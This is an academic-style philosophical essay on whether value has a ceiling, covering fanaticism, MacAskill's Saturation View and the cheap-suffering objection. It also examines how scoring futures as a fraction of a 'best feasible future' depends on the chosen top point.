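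Someone might also object that certain goods are infinitely better than others. Suppose no number of blueberries is as good as one banana, and no number of bananas is as good as one human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that ordinary numbers can express this ranking in a finite universe. If there can be at most nine of each, we can value a blueberry at 1, a banana at 10 and a life at 100. (Their own formula would value a life at only 82, which is too low, because nine bananas and nine blueberries would then be worth 99.)

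These numbers work for guaranteed outcomes but not for gambles. With them, a 5% chance of saving a life is worth 5, less than a banana, but someone who thinks a life is infinitely better than a banana would choose any chance of saving a life over the banana. Larger numbers would solve this if there were a smallest probability that mattered, so Sandberg and Manheim argue that there is. They imagine Robert, who thinks he has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving $100 billion. If the money seemed to arrive, he should think it more likely that he was deluded or that the bank had made a mistake. They find it absurd for him to act for the sake of an outcome if no evidence could convince him that it had happened.

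The example is weaker than it looks. Any particular order of two shuffled packs of cards has a chance of less than 1 in 10¹³⁵, yet we can be convinced that it came up by looking at the cards. Sandberg and Manheim's actual limit depends on the number of quantum states of the visible universe and is far lower, so the cards aren't a counterexample to it. But we also care about outcomes we could never confirm, such as how our grandchildren will fare after we die. An outcome can therefore matter to a decision even if the decision-maker could never have enough evidence that it happened.

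Even if every step of the argument succeeds, it applies only to what we can achieve, not to what God could create. The best achievable future would also still be so far better than anything we know that a civilisation could keep improving for billions of years without coming near it.

### A small chance of infinite value

Sandberg and Manheim can't rule out that physics allows infinite value. When they wrote, the measured strength of dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, was far from the point at which expansion would stop putting galaxies out of reach. Life could go on forever only if the acceleration ended and matter lasted indefinitely. They add that physicists have tended to discover new limits, such as the speed of light, and have seldom removed old ones. These are good reasons to assign the possibility of infinite value a low probability, but not a probability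 of 0.

Even a low probability of infinite value can make the expected value of the future infinite. Someone who maximizes expected value would then care more about that chance than about everything physicists think likely. Sandberg and Manheim concede this and question whether we should maximize expected value here. One common reason for maximizing it is that good and bad luck average out over many bets, but nobody can bet repeatedly on which laws of physics are true.

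The reply works against someone who simply adds up welfare and multiplies it by probabilities, but it fails if value is measured on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, because the numbers on that scale already reflect which gambles are better than others. If we refuse to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of endless happiness, then either endless happiness doesn't have infinite value on that scale, or our preferences break the rules the scale depends on. So even with the physical argument, we still have to ask whether value itself is bounded.

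There may also be infinite value in parts of the universe we can't reach. Sandberg and Manheim say that this doesn't matter to our decisions, because we can make only a finite difference. They discuss Boltzmann brains, which would form by chance from random fluctuations long after the stars had gone out. Given infinite time, there could be infinitely many, and nothing we do now would change what they experience. But Sandberg and Manheim admit that an act that destroyed space and time would be an exception, because it would prevent these brains from existing. Their reply also assumes that only the causal effects of our choices count. Evidential decision theorists also count what our choices are evidence for, and each choice might be evidence of what infinitely many similar people do elsewhere.

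### Fanaticism

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. They compare a guarantee of this future with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise leads to extinction. They count 20 billion galaxies within reach. If value is proportional to the resources a civilisation uses well, the gamble is worth about as much as 200,000 flourishing galaxies, while the utopia occupies a small part of one. The gamble is then far better, although it almost certainly ends in extinction.

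A view is fanatical if it implies that for any certain good and any chance, however small, there is some prize so valuable that the small chance of it is better. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, presents a tempting argument for fanaticism. It starts with a guarantee of some very good outcome. Giving that up for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare looks like an improvement, and so does each further trade that reduces the chance by the same small proportion and multiplies the prize by ten. After 50,000 such trades, we have a chance of about 2 in 10²² of winning 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times as much welfare, and almost certainly get nothing.

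In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every response to the paradox has a serious drawback. We can refuse one of the trades, but then we must sometimes turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a very small extra risk. We can accept every trade and still deny that the last gamble is better than the original guarantee, but then "better than" isn't transitive. Otherwise we have to accept the last gamble in place of the guarantee.

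A ceiling on value prevents fanaticism, the willingness to give up a guaranteed good outcome for a tiny chance of a vastly better one. If no outcome can be worth more than 1, the guaranteed outcome is worth 0.5, and failure is worth 0, then no gamble with less than an even chance of success can beat the guarantee. The drawback is that someone already near the ceiling will refuse even a small risk of losing what they have, however large the prize. Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities, but as the Forethought draft points out, this violates the standard axioms of expected utility theory, whereas a ceiling is consistent with them.

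### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Unbounded value also conflicts with rules about gambles that look harder to give up than a dislike of long shots. Consider three:

- Between gambles with finitely many outcomes, the one with the higher expected value is better.
- A gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Gambles with the same chances of the same values are equally good.
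- If one gamble would be better than another whatever we learned about some question, it is better before we learn the answer.

Suppose a red ticket gives 2ⁿ units of value if a coin first lands heads on toss *n*, and a blue ticket does the same with another coin. The tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. By the second rule, reducing every blue prize by one unit makes the blue ticket worse than the red one.

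But suppose we learn that the red ticket will pay 1,024. The reduced blue ticket is better than that. If we capped the original blue prizes at 2²⁰⁰⁰ and then took off the unit, the ticket would have finitely many possible prizes and an expected value of 2,000, and removing the cap can only make it better. With a high enough cap, the same reasoning works whatever the red ticket pays. So by the third rule, the reduced blue ticket is better than the red one, although we have just shown that it is worse.

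The argument fails if value has a ceiling. For example, if the prizes are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, each ticket has an expected value of 2/3, so learning that the red ticket will pay 0.999 gives us no reason to prefer the blue one.

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the researcher Paul Christiano writes that he doesn't think it crazy to have values without a limit, but that anyone who does will probably have to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, or at least stop basing decisions on them. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Russell and Isaacs (2021) for the claim that maximising expected total welfare conflicts either with general versions of the usual axioms or with the kinds of arguments people give for those axioms. One reader replied that we could simply put a bound on utility.

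A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* replies differently, arguing that unbounded value causes no problems if extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, the expected value is finite if the chance of a prize of 2ⁿ is proportional to 1/4ⁿ. The mathematics is right, but this reply requires us to give zero probability to prospects like the red ticket, since even a one in a billion chance of holding one has infinite expected value. Such prospects arise easily, as in Ord's example of an extinction risk that falls every century.

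These results are a strong reason to take a ceiling seriously, but they don't prove that there is one. A defender of unbounded value can give up the third rule for questions with infinitely many possible answers, much as Arntzenius and colleagues deny that Eve should take every piece of the apple merely because each piece would improve her selection.

### A ceiling for the universe or for humanity

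A ceiling could apply to the value of the whole universe. Suppose a universe containing *x* units of good is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). If it contains only what humanity produces, our first unit raises its value from 0 to 0.5, and our next 99 units raise it by only 0.49. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the universe is probably vast and may contain a great many other civilisations. If they have already produced a million units, our second unit adds almost as much as our first. Within the small range that we can affect, value then rises almost in proportion to what we produce.

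The main objection to this kind of ceiling is that it changes very little in practice. We would still prefer a 0.001% chance of filling the galaxies to a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because even 20 billion galaxies might be a small part of the universe. We would also have to find out how well distant aliens were doing before deciding which risks to take.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. A common-sense utopia might then get us most of the way there. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this violates stochastic dominance, which is the second of the rules for gambles above. An example with three equally likely possibilities shows how:

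| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the universe if we do nothing | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Value of the universe if we act | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Difference we make | +11 | −4 | −4 |

If we act, the universe is equally likely to be worth 1, 6 or 11. If we do nothing, it is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10. Acting is clearly better for the universe. But suppose acting would give 11 where doing nothing gives 0, 1 where it gives 5, and 6 where it gives 10. The differences are then 11, −4 and −4. If a difference can't count for more than 5 in either direction, the 11 counts as only 5. The total is −3, so on this view we should do nothing.

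This objection seems decisive if what matters is how good the universe is. People may reasonably care about their own contribution, which gives them a reason to take pride in what they do, but it is hard to see how this could make a less promising universe the better choice.

### The Saturation View

With his Saturation View, MacAskill tries to give value a ceiling for a reason unrelated to gambles. He begins with two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, although total, average and minimum welfare are all at least as high in Homogeneity.

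His view treats the possible kinds of experience as points on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and some of the area around it. The brighter an area already is, the less another experience adds, and no area can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences minus a similar total for its bad ones.

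The Forethought draft includes a toy model with nine kinds of experience arranged in a three-by-three grid. Barely good experiences belong in the middle cell and add welfare only to that cell. Each of the other kinds spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and the cells next to it, including diagonally. If the welfare reaching a cell adds up to *x*, the cell is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). If *x* were 1 in every cell, the world would be worth 9 × 1/2 = 4.5. With 9 in every cell it would be worth 8.1, and with 99 it would be worth 8.91. The spreading makes it impossible for all the cells to be exactly equal, but the world's value still approaches 9 as the welfare in every cell grows without limit. No finite world reaches this supremum, so no finite world is best.

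Worlds with less variety have lower ceilings. Copies of a single life can reach at most six cells, so a world containing only such copies is always worth less than 6. Barely good lives can reach only the middle cell, so their total value is less than 1 however many there are. On this view, adding a good life to a finite population always makes the world a little better, as in the argument for the no-best-world thesis, but adding the same kind of life forever doesn't make the world's value approach that of the best worlds.

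MacAskill thinks this explains where to stop in the series of gambles. The early gambles are good because ten times as much welfare can include new kinds of experience. Eventually most kinds of experience are already abundant, and we could get ten times as much welfare only by adding near-copies of existing experiences. At that point the gain is no longer worth even a small risk.

This is a better reason for a ceiling than mathematical convenience, but the value of variety doesn't guarantee one. Each near-copy could add less than the last while the total still grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. There might also be infinitely many kinds of experience, all quite different and all equally worth having. So MacAskill has to assume that the total brightness available across the landscape is finite. He says we can either look for independent support for this assumption or accept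 it because the resulting theory is attractive. If we do the latter, we are still adopting the ceiling partly to avoid fanaticism.

In the full theory, each experience lights up only a tiny part of the landscape, and copies count almost fully until there are a great many, so in ordinary cases the view agrees closely with adding up welfare. It also partly avoids the complaint about aliens, because their lives affect our choices only if they are similar to lives we might create, though in that case we would still have to know about them.

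### Critics of the value of variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill, in the follow-up post *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept such changes too. He adds that if we were choosing a very long life, most of us would prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetitions of the best one, even if we could never get bored. He argues that if the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, we should want the same variety across lives.

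The comparison is appealing, but someone who chooses a varied life has a richer life as a result, whereas nobody in Variety lives all the different lives, so nobody gets the benefit of the variety. MacAskill suggests that we might, morally speaking, all be living one life, but a critic who rejects this can accept his judgement about long lives and still prefer Homogeneity.

Another reader worried that the view favours inequality, because it might be better to make one person a tycoon than to improve a billion similar lives. MacAskill answers that a person's level of welfare doesn't count towards variety, so enriching someone adds variety only if it changes what their life is like. An unequal world can still be better because it is more varied. In the original draft he also notes that if we apply the view to whole lives, it favours helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary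 ones, even when the people with ordinary lives are worse off. This is a major reason he prefers to apply it to experiences. But even then, a new kind of experience can take priority over relieving a more familiar need.

### A perfect world or endless improvement

In the toy model, value never reaches the ceiling because populations are finite. If the population is infinite, MacAskill has to choose between two versions of the view.

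The simpler version counts an infinite amount of welfare in a cell as ∞ and gives that cell a value of exactly 1. If every cell has infinite welfare and nothing bad happens, the world is worth 9. This world reaches the supremum, and MacAskill allows that we could call it a "perfect world". Adding another good life or making everyone in it happier wouldn't improve it. There would be best worlds, but for a disappointing reason, since a perfect world could contain many people whose lives could easily have been better.

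A comment on MacAskill's post argues that a large and varied enough universe would contain every possible kind of experience infinitely many times. On the simpler version, nothing we did would then make the universe any better. The draft acknowledges the problem and says our universe may well be like this.

The other version measures the welfare in each cell with hyperreal numbers. A cell with ω units of welfare is worth ω/(ω + 1), which is less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount, and adding one more unit raises its value by a smaller infinitesimal. In this version, every additional good life improves the world. MacAskill leans towards it, but it brings back the problem that any world can be improved, because there is always a number larger than ω. So no world is perfect, although all the fully lit ones have the same value if we ignore infinitesimals.

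The hyperreal version also answers paralysis better than it may seem to. If we are certain that the universe is fully lit, we can still compare infinitesimal gains. If we think there is even a 1% chance that it isn't, that possibility will nearly always decide what we should do, because 1% of an ordinary gain is greater than any infinitesimal. Infinitesimal gains, like Ord's totals, can depend on the choice of an ultrafilter, but on MacAskill's view that choice matters only between worlds whose ordinary values are equal.

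### Cheap suffering

The strongest objection is that if bad experiences follow the same rule as good ones, each further case of some kind of suffering matters less than the one before, and eventually hardly at all. Suppose that, in the toy model, a world contains so much of one kind of torture that every cell it affects already has at least 9,999 units of suffering. However many more people suffer in that way, those cells can get worse by no more than 0.0006 in total. If the middle cell has no good experiences in it yet, one barely good life worth 0.005 adds almost 0.005 to the value of the world. Creating that life together with a trillion more victims of the same torture would therefore improve the world.

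MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it part of the strongest case against his view. In 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill described a similar implication of other views with a lower bound as "totally wrong".

MacAskill replies that any view that puts a lower limit on value and ranks options by expected value has a similar problem. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering, and you don't know which. You can arrange for one barely good life to exist if it is empty, and for a trillion people to suffer if it is full. If the full universe already contains enough suffering, the trillion victims barely lower its value, so the view tells you to agree to the arrangement. This shows that the problem is widespread, but doesn't make it easier to accept. MacAskill also suggests setting the lower limit astronomically far down, so that additional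 suffering would count for very little only in extraordinary circumstances.

Some readers found it implausible that many kinds of torture are worse than the same amount of a single kind. MacAskill answers that the view could treat all suffering as one kind. But if the value of that kind still has a lower limit, all suffering counts towards it, so once a world contained enough of one sort of misery, adding any other sort would make it only slightly worse.

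The alternative is to have no lower limit, so that twice as much suffering is always twice as bad. Added suffering would then no longer matter less and less as the total grows, but fanaticism would return. A tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certainty of the best possible future, and enough lives just barely worse than nothing would outweigh any number of blissful ones. MacAskill thinks this would undermine much of the reason for adopting his view. But someone who finds the discounting of added suffering harder to accept than fanaticism about preventing it could remove the lower limit and keep the upper one. They could then still conclude that finite worlds can approach a ceiling without any of them being best.

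## Measuring a future as a fraction of the best

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) suggests that we have a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if we survive we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. He concludes that there is more room to improve the futures in which we survive than to raise our chance of surviving. Whether he is right depends on what the 10% is a fraction of, which is unclear if no future is best.

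### From extinction to a best feasible future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future, which scores 1. Extinction, meaning that no humans are left and no morally valuable successor replaces them, scores 0. They score other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes, so a future that scores 0.3 is as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

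A future counts as "mostly great" if it scores more than 0.5, and as a "eutopia" if it scores more than 0.9. Value doesn't jump at either threshold. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, because each is as good as a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of reaching the top point instead of extinction.

A future can be wonderful to live in and still have a low score. If many wonderful futures score less than 0.5, we should hope for a 60% chance of a eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction rather than a guarantee of one of those wonderful futures. Even if the eutopia scores only 0.9, the gamble has a value of 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that we could hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to take it, because it would expose other people to an enormous risk. Someone who thinks it absurd even to hope for the gamble should give those wonderful futures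 higher scores.

### A percentile in place of a maximum

Moorhouse and MacAskill set the top of this scale at a percentile rather than a maximum. They count a future as best feasible if it is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Among 10,000 equally likely futures, only the best would qualify.

Measuring futures against the 99.99th percentile lets Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid the no-best-world problem. Even if every future has a better one, there is still a level that only one future in 10,000 reaches. But if some futures can't be ranked against each other, there may be no fact about which of them is at that percentile. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness, the assumption that any two futures can be ranked, a very substantive assumption and leave others to investigate what happens without it.

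A percentile also requires probabilities, and people disagree about those. In a note, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they want neither to assume a single objective probability distribution over futures nor to use the reader's own. If the top point were the 99.99th percentile of whatever you now believe, you could never change your mind about how good it is. The top point would also move whenever our prospects changed. A policy that made every future twice as good would double the value of the top point, so no future's score would rise. They compare this to an oasis that recedes as we approach it.

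Moorhouse and MacAskill's solution is a "pseudo-objective" probability distribution, which represents what someone much better informed than us would believe. This person still couldn't predict chaotic processes, in which tiny differences have large effects. Moorhouse and MacAskill also want "best feasible future" to keep referring to the same future even if the probabilities later change.

Keeping the top point fixed is sensible and makes the scale easier to understand. The French scientists who introduced the metre meant it to be a fraction of the Earth's meridian. When later surveys showed that they had got the fraction slightly wrong, the metre stayed the same length. Similarly, the percentile only has to pick out a future to measure others against. We can then compare others with that future without asking how likely it is.

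It is harder to say how well informed the imagined person should be. Suppose an undiscovered fact determines whether the value of the future is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100, and we think the two cases equally likely. The 99.99th percentile of our distribution is then almost 100. For someone who knew that the range was 0 to 1, it would be almost 1. A future worth 0.5 would score 0.5% on our probabilities and 50% on theirs. Since we lack the better informed person's knowledge, we can only guess where the top point is.

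In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell take the percentile from "your probability distribution" instead. This is easier to apply, but the score can mislead if we move the top point when we learn something. Suppose we expect the future to be worth 10 and put the top point, the 99.99th percentile, at 100. Bad news then lowers our estimates to 8 and 40. If we moved the top point to 40, the expected score would rise from 10% to 20% even though our prospects had got worse. To avoid this, MacAskill and Trammell tell readers to keep using the original top point.

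### Futures above the top point

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that any future at or above the 99.99th percentile is a best feasible future, and that best feasible futures have a value of 1. Both statements can be true only if all these futures are equally good. If one of them, G, is better than another, B, then a guarantee of G is better than a guarantee of B, so G must have the higher value.

The obvious fix is to give the future at the percentile a score of 1 and let better futures score higher. MacAskill and Trammell do this in a note to their supplement, where they write that value can in principle exceed 1. But a score of 1 then no longer means that nothing better is feasible.

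It also means that the average score can be above 100%. Suppose one future in 100,000 is a million times as good as the top point. If no future is worse than extinction, these futures alone bring the average score to at least 1,000%, even though 9,999 futures in 10,000 score no more than 100%. MacAskill and Trammell nevertheless treat 100% as the ceiling on the average score of futures in which we survive. That is justified only if futures above the percentile are not too much better than the future at that percentile, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

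Alternatively, we could keep the stipulation and count every future above the percentile as worth exactly 1. But this would make us indifferent between G and B, although G is better. It would also cap value without any of the arguments for bounded theories.

### Substitutes for a maximum

A percentile is only one of the things that could take the place of a best future:

| Top point | What it requires | Score of a future with finite value |
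|---|---|---|
| Finite supremum | A ceiling on value | Its share of the ceiling, never more than 1 |
| Infinite supremum | Nothing | 0 |
| Percentile | Probabilities and a complete ranking | Depends on the percentile and can exceed 1 |
| Fixed reference future | One agreed future | Any number |
| Infinite hyperreal value | One agreed infinite future | Zero or infinitesimal |

A finite supremum is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "the best possible". We can use it even if no future attains it, though we then can't use a future with that value as the prize in a gamble. Suppose the possible futures have the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and extinction is worth 0. Compare a guarantee of the first future with a gamble between a better future and extinction. If the chance of the better future is above 1/2, the gamble is better than the guarantee as long as that future is good enough,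 but if the chance is exactly 1/2, no future is good enough. So the first future scores 0.5, which is also its value divided by the supremum of 1. In practice, though, we may have no idea how high the supremum is, and it might be so far above anything likely to happen that nearly all realistic futures would score close to 0.

If the values of futures rise without limit, the same test gives every future a score of 0. For any future and any chance above zero, however small, there is another future so good that this chance of getting it is better than getting the first for certain. A miserable future barely better than extinction and a paradise lasting a billion years would both achieve 0% of what is possible. So "10% of the best" can't mean 10% of the supremum here.

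A percentile usually avoids this result, but it can fail if some futures are infinitely good. If more than one future in 10,000 has infinite value, the future at the 99.99th percentile does too, and every finite future scores 0. If fewer do, the future at that percentile has finite value, and the infinitely good futures have infinite scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that someone who adds up welfare might try to maximise the chance of producing infinite value. A scale with 1 for infinite value and 0 for everything finite would suit that person, because a prospect's score would be its chance of infinite value, but it couldn't distinguish between finite futures.

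We can use hyperreal numbers to give infinite futures different values, but there is no largest hyperreal, so we still have to choose which infinite future counts as 1. Finite futures then score zero or an infinitesimal amount. Ramsey added up how far each generation falls short of Bliss, which avoids dividing by infinity but gives a distance from the ideal rather than a fraction of it.

Measuring futures against a fixed reference future requires neither an upper bound on value nor probabilities. For example, we could give Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia a score of 1. They suppose, for illustration, that this utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two bounded ones. With the utopia as the unit, a best feasible future is instead worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1.25 on the bounded ones.

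These numbers contain the same information as the originals, but 1 no longer looks like the most we can hope for. With a reference future, we can say how many times as good one future is as another, but not how much of the possible value we have achieved. If value has no upper limit, these ratios may be all there is to know. The percentile definition, with its top point held fixed, is one way of choosing a reference future.

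### Five things to get right

In a simple model by Moorhouse and MacAskill, value has a ceiling, and the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Because they multiply, one low factor can make a future's value low even if the others are high. If four factors are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.1, their average is 0.74 but the future is worth only about 0.066.

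The average value of a factor is 1/2, so the average value of a future is 1/2⁵, or about 0.031. The supremum is 1, which no future attains because every factor is below 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the best feasible future in this model is worth about 0.48, but this is the 99.9th percentile rather than the 99.99th, which their definition requires. The 99.99th is about 0.64. That figure and the scores in this table are arithmetic from their model, not numbers they give:

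| Top point | Its value | Score of the average future | Chance that a future is mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremum | 1 | 3% | 0.08% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 7% | 1.6% |

The average future falls far short of the top point, whichever top point we choose. The difference between 3% and 7% doesn't matter if we only want to know whether the average future loses most of the possible value.

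The choice of top point has more effect on the chance of a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it makes mostly great futures very unlikely (for example, a chance below 1%) unless people deliberately aim for the best. By that standard, this way of valuing futures is fussy if the top point is the 99.99th percentile, but not if it is the 99.9th. The effect also grows with the number of factors. With ten factors, the average future achieves about 0.1% of the supremum but 0.9% of the value at the 99.99th percentile.

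### A long tail of better futures

Without a ceiling, a future's score can depend almost entirely on which percentile we choose as the top point. Suppose the chance that a future is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*, for every *x* from 1 upwards. Then one future in ten is worth more than 10, and one in a thousand is worth more than 1,000. A future worth 1,000 is at the 99.9th percentile, so it scores 100% if we set the top point there. The same future scores 10% if we use the 99.99th percentile, which is worth 10,000, and 1% if we use the 99.999th, which is worth 100,000. (This example is not from Moorhouse and MacAskill.)

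The choice of four nines rather than three or five seems arbitrary, but it determines whether a future counts as best feasible or as a hundredth as good.

The average value in this example is infinite, because futures worth between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 to the average, and so does every further tenfold range, such as 10 to 100. The average score is therefore also infinite, whichever percentile we use as the top point. If we instead capped the value of every future at the 99.99th percentile, the average value would be about 10.2 and the average score only 0.1%.

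The results are less extreme if value has an upper limit. Suppose physics prevents any future from being worth more than 10²⁰, and every future that would have exceeded this limit is worth exactly 10²⁰. The average value is then about 47, or 0.5% of the value at the 99.99th percentile. But a future worth 1,000 still scores 100%, 10% or 1%, depending on which percentile it is measured against.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think long tails are likely, at least in how much value different uses of the same resources would produce. They point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have long tails. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the distant future, since the survey was preliminary and an intense experience needn't be a valuable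 one. But we don't have good evidence that the tail is short either, so changing the percentile might affect the scores substantially.

### Averaging over moral views

Scores from 0 to 1 also seem to give different moral views a common unit, which is appealing when we are unsure which view is right. Suppose we have equal confidence in the unbounded view and the two bounded views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on these views respectively, for an average of 0.533. Guaranteeing common-sense utopia would then be about as good as a 53% chance of a best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

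But this assumes that the difference between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on all three views. We could just as well assume that the views agree on how much better common-sense utopia is than extinction. A best feasible future would then be worth 10,000 utopias on the unbounded view and 1.25 on each of the others, for an average of about 3,334. Utopia would be worth 0.03% of a best feasible future instead of 53%, even though we would not have changed our confidence in any view or what it implies by itself.

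Moorhouse and MacAskill reject using the 0-to-1 scale as a common unit across views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future vastly better. Anyone who kept that future's value at 1 would have had to cut the score of every familiar benefit on that view to less than a billionth of what it was before. The unbounded view would then have lost nearly all its influence over choices between such benefits, just because the universe turned out to be larger than expected.

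They find it more plausible to use the spread of values on each view as the unit, so that one standard deviation matters equally whichever view is right. This unit doesn't depend on a single top value, but the standard deviation must be finite. In the example where the chance of a value above *x* is 1/*x*, it is infinite and so can't serve as a unit.

### Room for improvement

MacAskill's claim that there is more room to improve surviving futures than to raise the chance of survival relies on two numbers. Let *S* be the chance that we survive this century and *F* the average score of the futures in which we do. If we don't survive, the score is 0, so the expected score is *S* × *F*. He uses *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1 as an illustration, which gives 0.08. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, he puts the risk of not surviving a little below 20%, counting both extinction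 and being locked into a nearly worthless future.

Making survival certain without changing *F* would raise the expected score from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the top point without changing *S* would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. In general, the ratio of the second gain to the first is *S*(1 − *F*)/((1 − *S*)*F*). With *S* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.05 it is 361, and with *S* = 0.99 and *F* = 0.01 it is 9,801.

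The ratio is greater than 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*, but *F* depends on the top point. If we choose a top point ten times as good, as we would in the long-tailed example by going from the 99.99th to the 99.999th percentile, *F* falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the ratio rises from 36 to 396. If we choose one a tenth as good as the original, *F* rises to 1 and the ratio is 0, so there seems to be no room for improvement. The ratio changes because each top point gives us a different improvement to imagine, in which every surviving future becomes as good as that point. How good each future is and how likely we are to survive stay the same.

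If value has no upper limit, we can make the ratio as large as we like by choosing a better top point. The claim that there is more room to improve surviving futures is then true in a sense, but only because any future could be better. Similarly, whatever number the person in the number-naming case names, we can say she has achieved a tiny fraction of what she could have by comparing it with a large enough number.

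*S* can depend on the top point too, because MacAskill and Trammell count a future worth less than 0.1% of the top point as a failure to survive. Suppose events this century will decide which of three futures we get: a 20% chance of one worth nothing, a 40% chance of one that scores 0.5%, and a 40% chance of one that scores 19.5%. Then *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, as before. If we make the top point ten times as good, the middle future scores 0.05% and no longer counts as survival. *S* falls to 0.4, *F* falls to 0.0195, and the ratio is about 34 instead of 396.

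The limit can classify futures strangely. On the unbounded view in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.01%. If we were locked into it this century, MacAskill and Trammell's definition would count this as a failure to survive, along with extinction. On a view where value is proportional to the resources we use well, the same would be true of an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

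If the top point is high enough, nearly every future that falls short of it counts as a failure to survive, and the distinction between survival and improvement disappears. This also affects a related argument. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that focusing only on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Suppose the likely futures are worth 0, 1 and 1,000. A future worth 1 is worthless compared with 1,000 but may be extremely good compared with 0. To decide whether these futures fall into two groups, we need to know how likely each one is and what we could do to change those chances, as well as their values.

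### The value of a particular action

The size of a loss is only part of the case for working on a problem, because we may be able to prevent very little of that loss. But people sometimes move directly from the size of the gap to a conclusion about what to work on. *The case for trying to make good futures better* argues that most of the value we stand to lose comes from failing to reach a near-best future, and that something responsible for most of the loss is probably worth working on if almost nobody else is.

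Changing the top point divides every gain by the same number, so it never affects how one action compares with another. Suppose one project would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, and another would raise the average score of surviving futures from 10% to 11%. The survival project adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the expected score, and the improvement project adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is eight times as much. If the top point were ten times as good, the improvement project would raise the average score from 1% to 1.1%. The survival project would then add 0.0001 and the improvement project 0.0008, which is still eight times as much.

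The choice of top point can seem to affect the comparison if we describe actions in percentage points. With the better top point, raising the average score by one percentage point, from 1% to 2%, would be 80 times as good as the survival project. But that is ten times as large an improvement as the project to raise the score can deliver.

MacAskill also says that raising the average score from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the 20% risk entirely, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 are both 0.1. Making surviving futures a quarter better on average is therefore worth as much as making survival certain. This holds for any top point. If the top point were ten times as good, the same improvement would take the average from 1% to 1.25%. This comparison is more informative than the claim about room for improvement, because we don't need to know how good the best futures are to ask whether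 anyone could make surviving futures a quarter better.

MacAskill and Trammell consider not only the size of the gap but also how neglected each problem is and how tractable it is, meaning what fraction of it a given effort would solve. With tractability defined this way, the choice of top point cancels out when we compare projects. With the original top point, the improvement project closes 1/90 of a gap worth 0.72, which gives 0.008. With the better one, it closes 1/990 of a gap worth 0.792, which gives 0.0008. The problem looks larger and harder to solve, but the project's value relative to the survival project is the same.

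But the top point cancels out only if we use the same one to estimate both size and tractability. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They also argue that problems which seem at all tractable often differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. That limit can't hold for every choice of top point. Making the top point a thousand times as good would make the problem of poor futures roughly a thousand times less tractable, because the same effort would close a much smaller share of the gap. Raising the top point while keeping the old tractability guess would therefore greatly overestimate the value of working on the problem.

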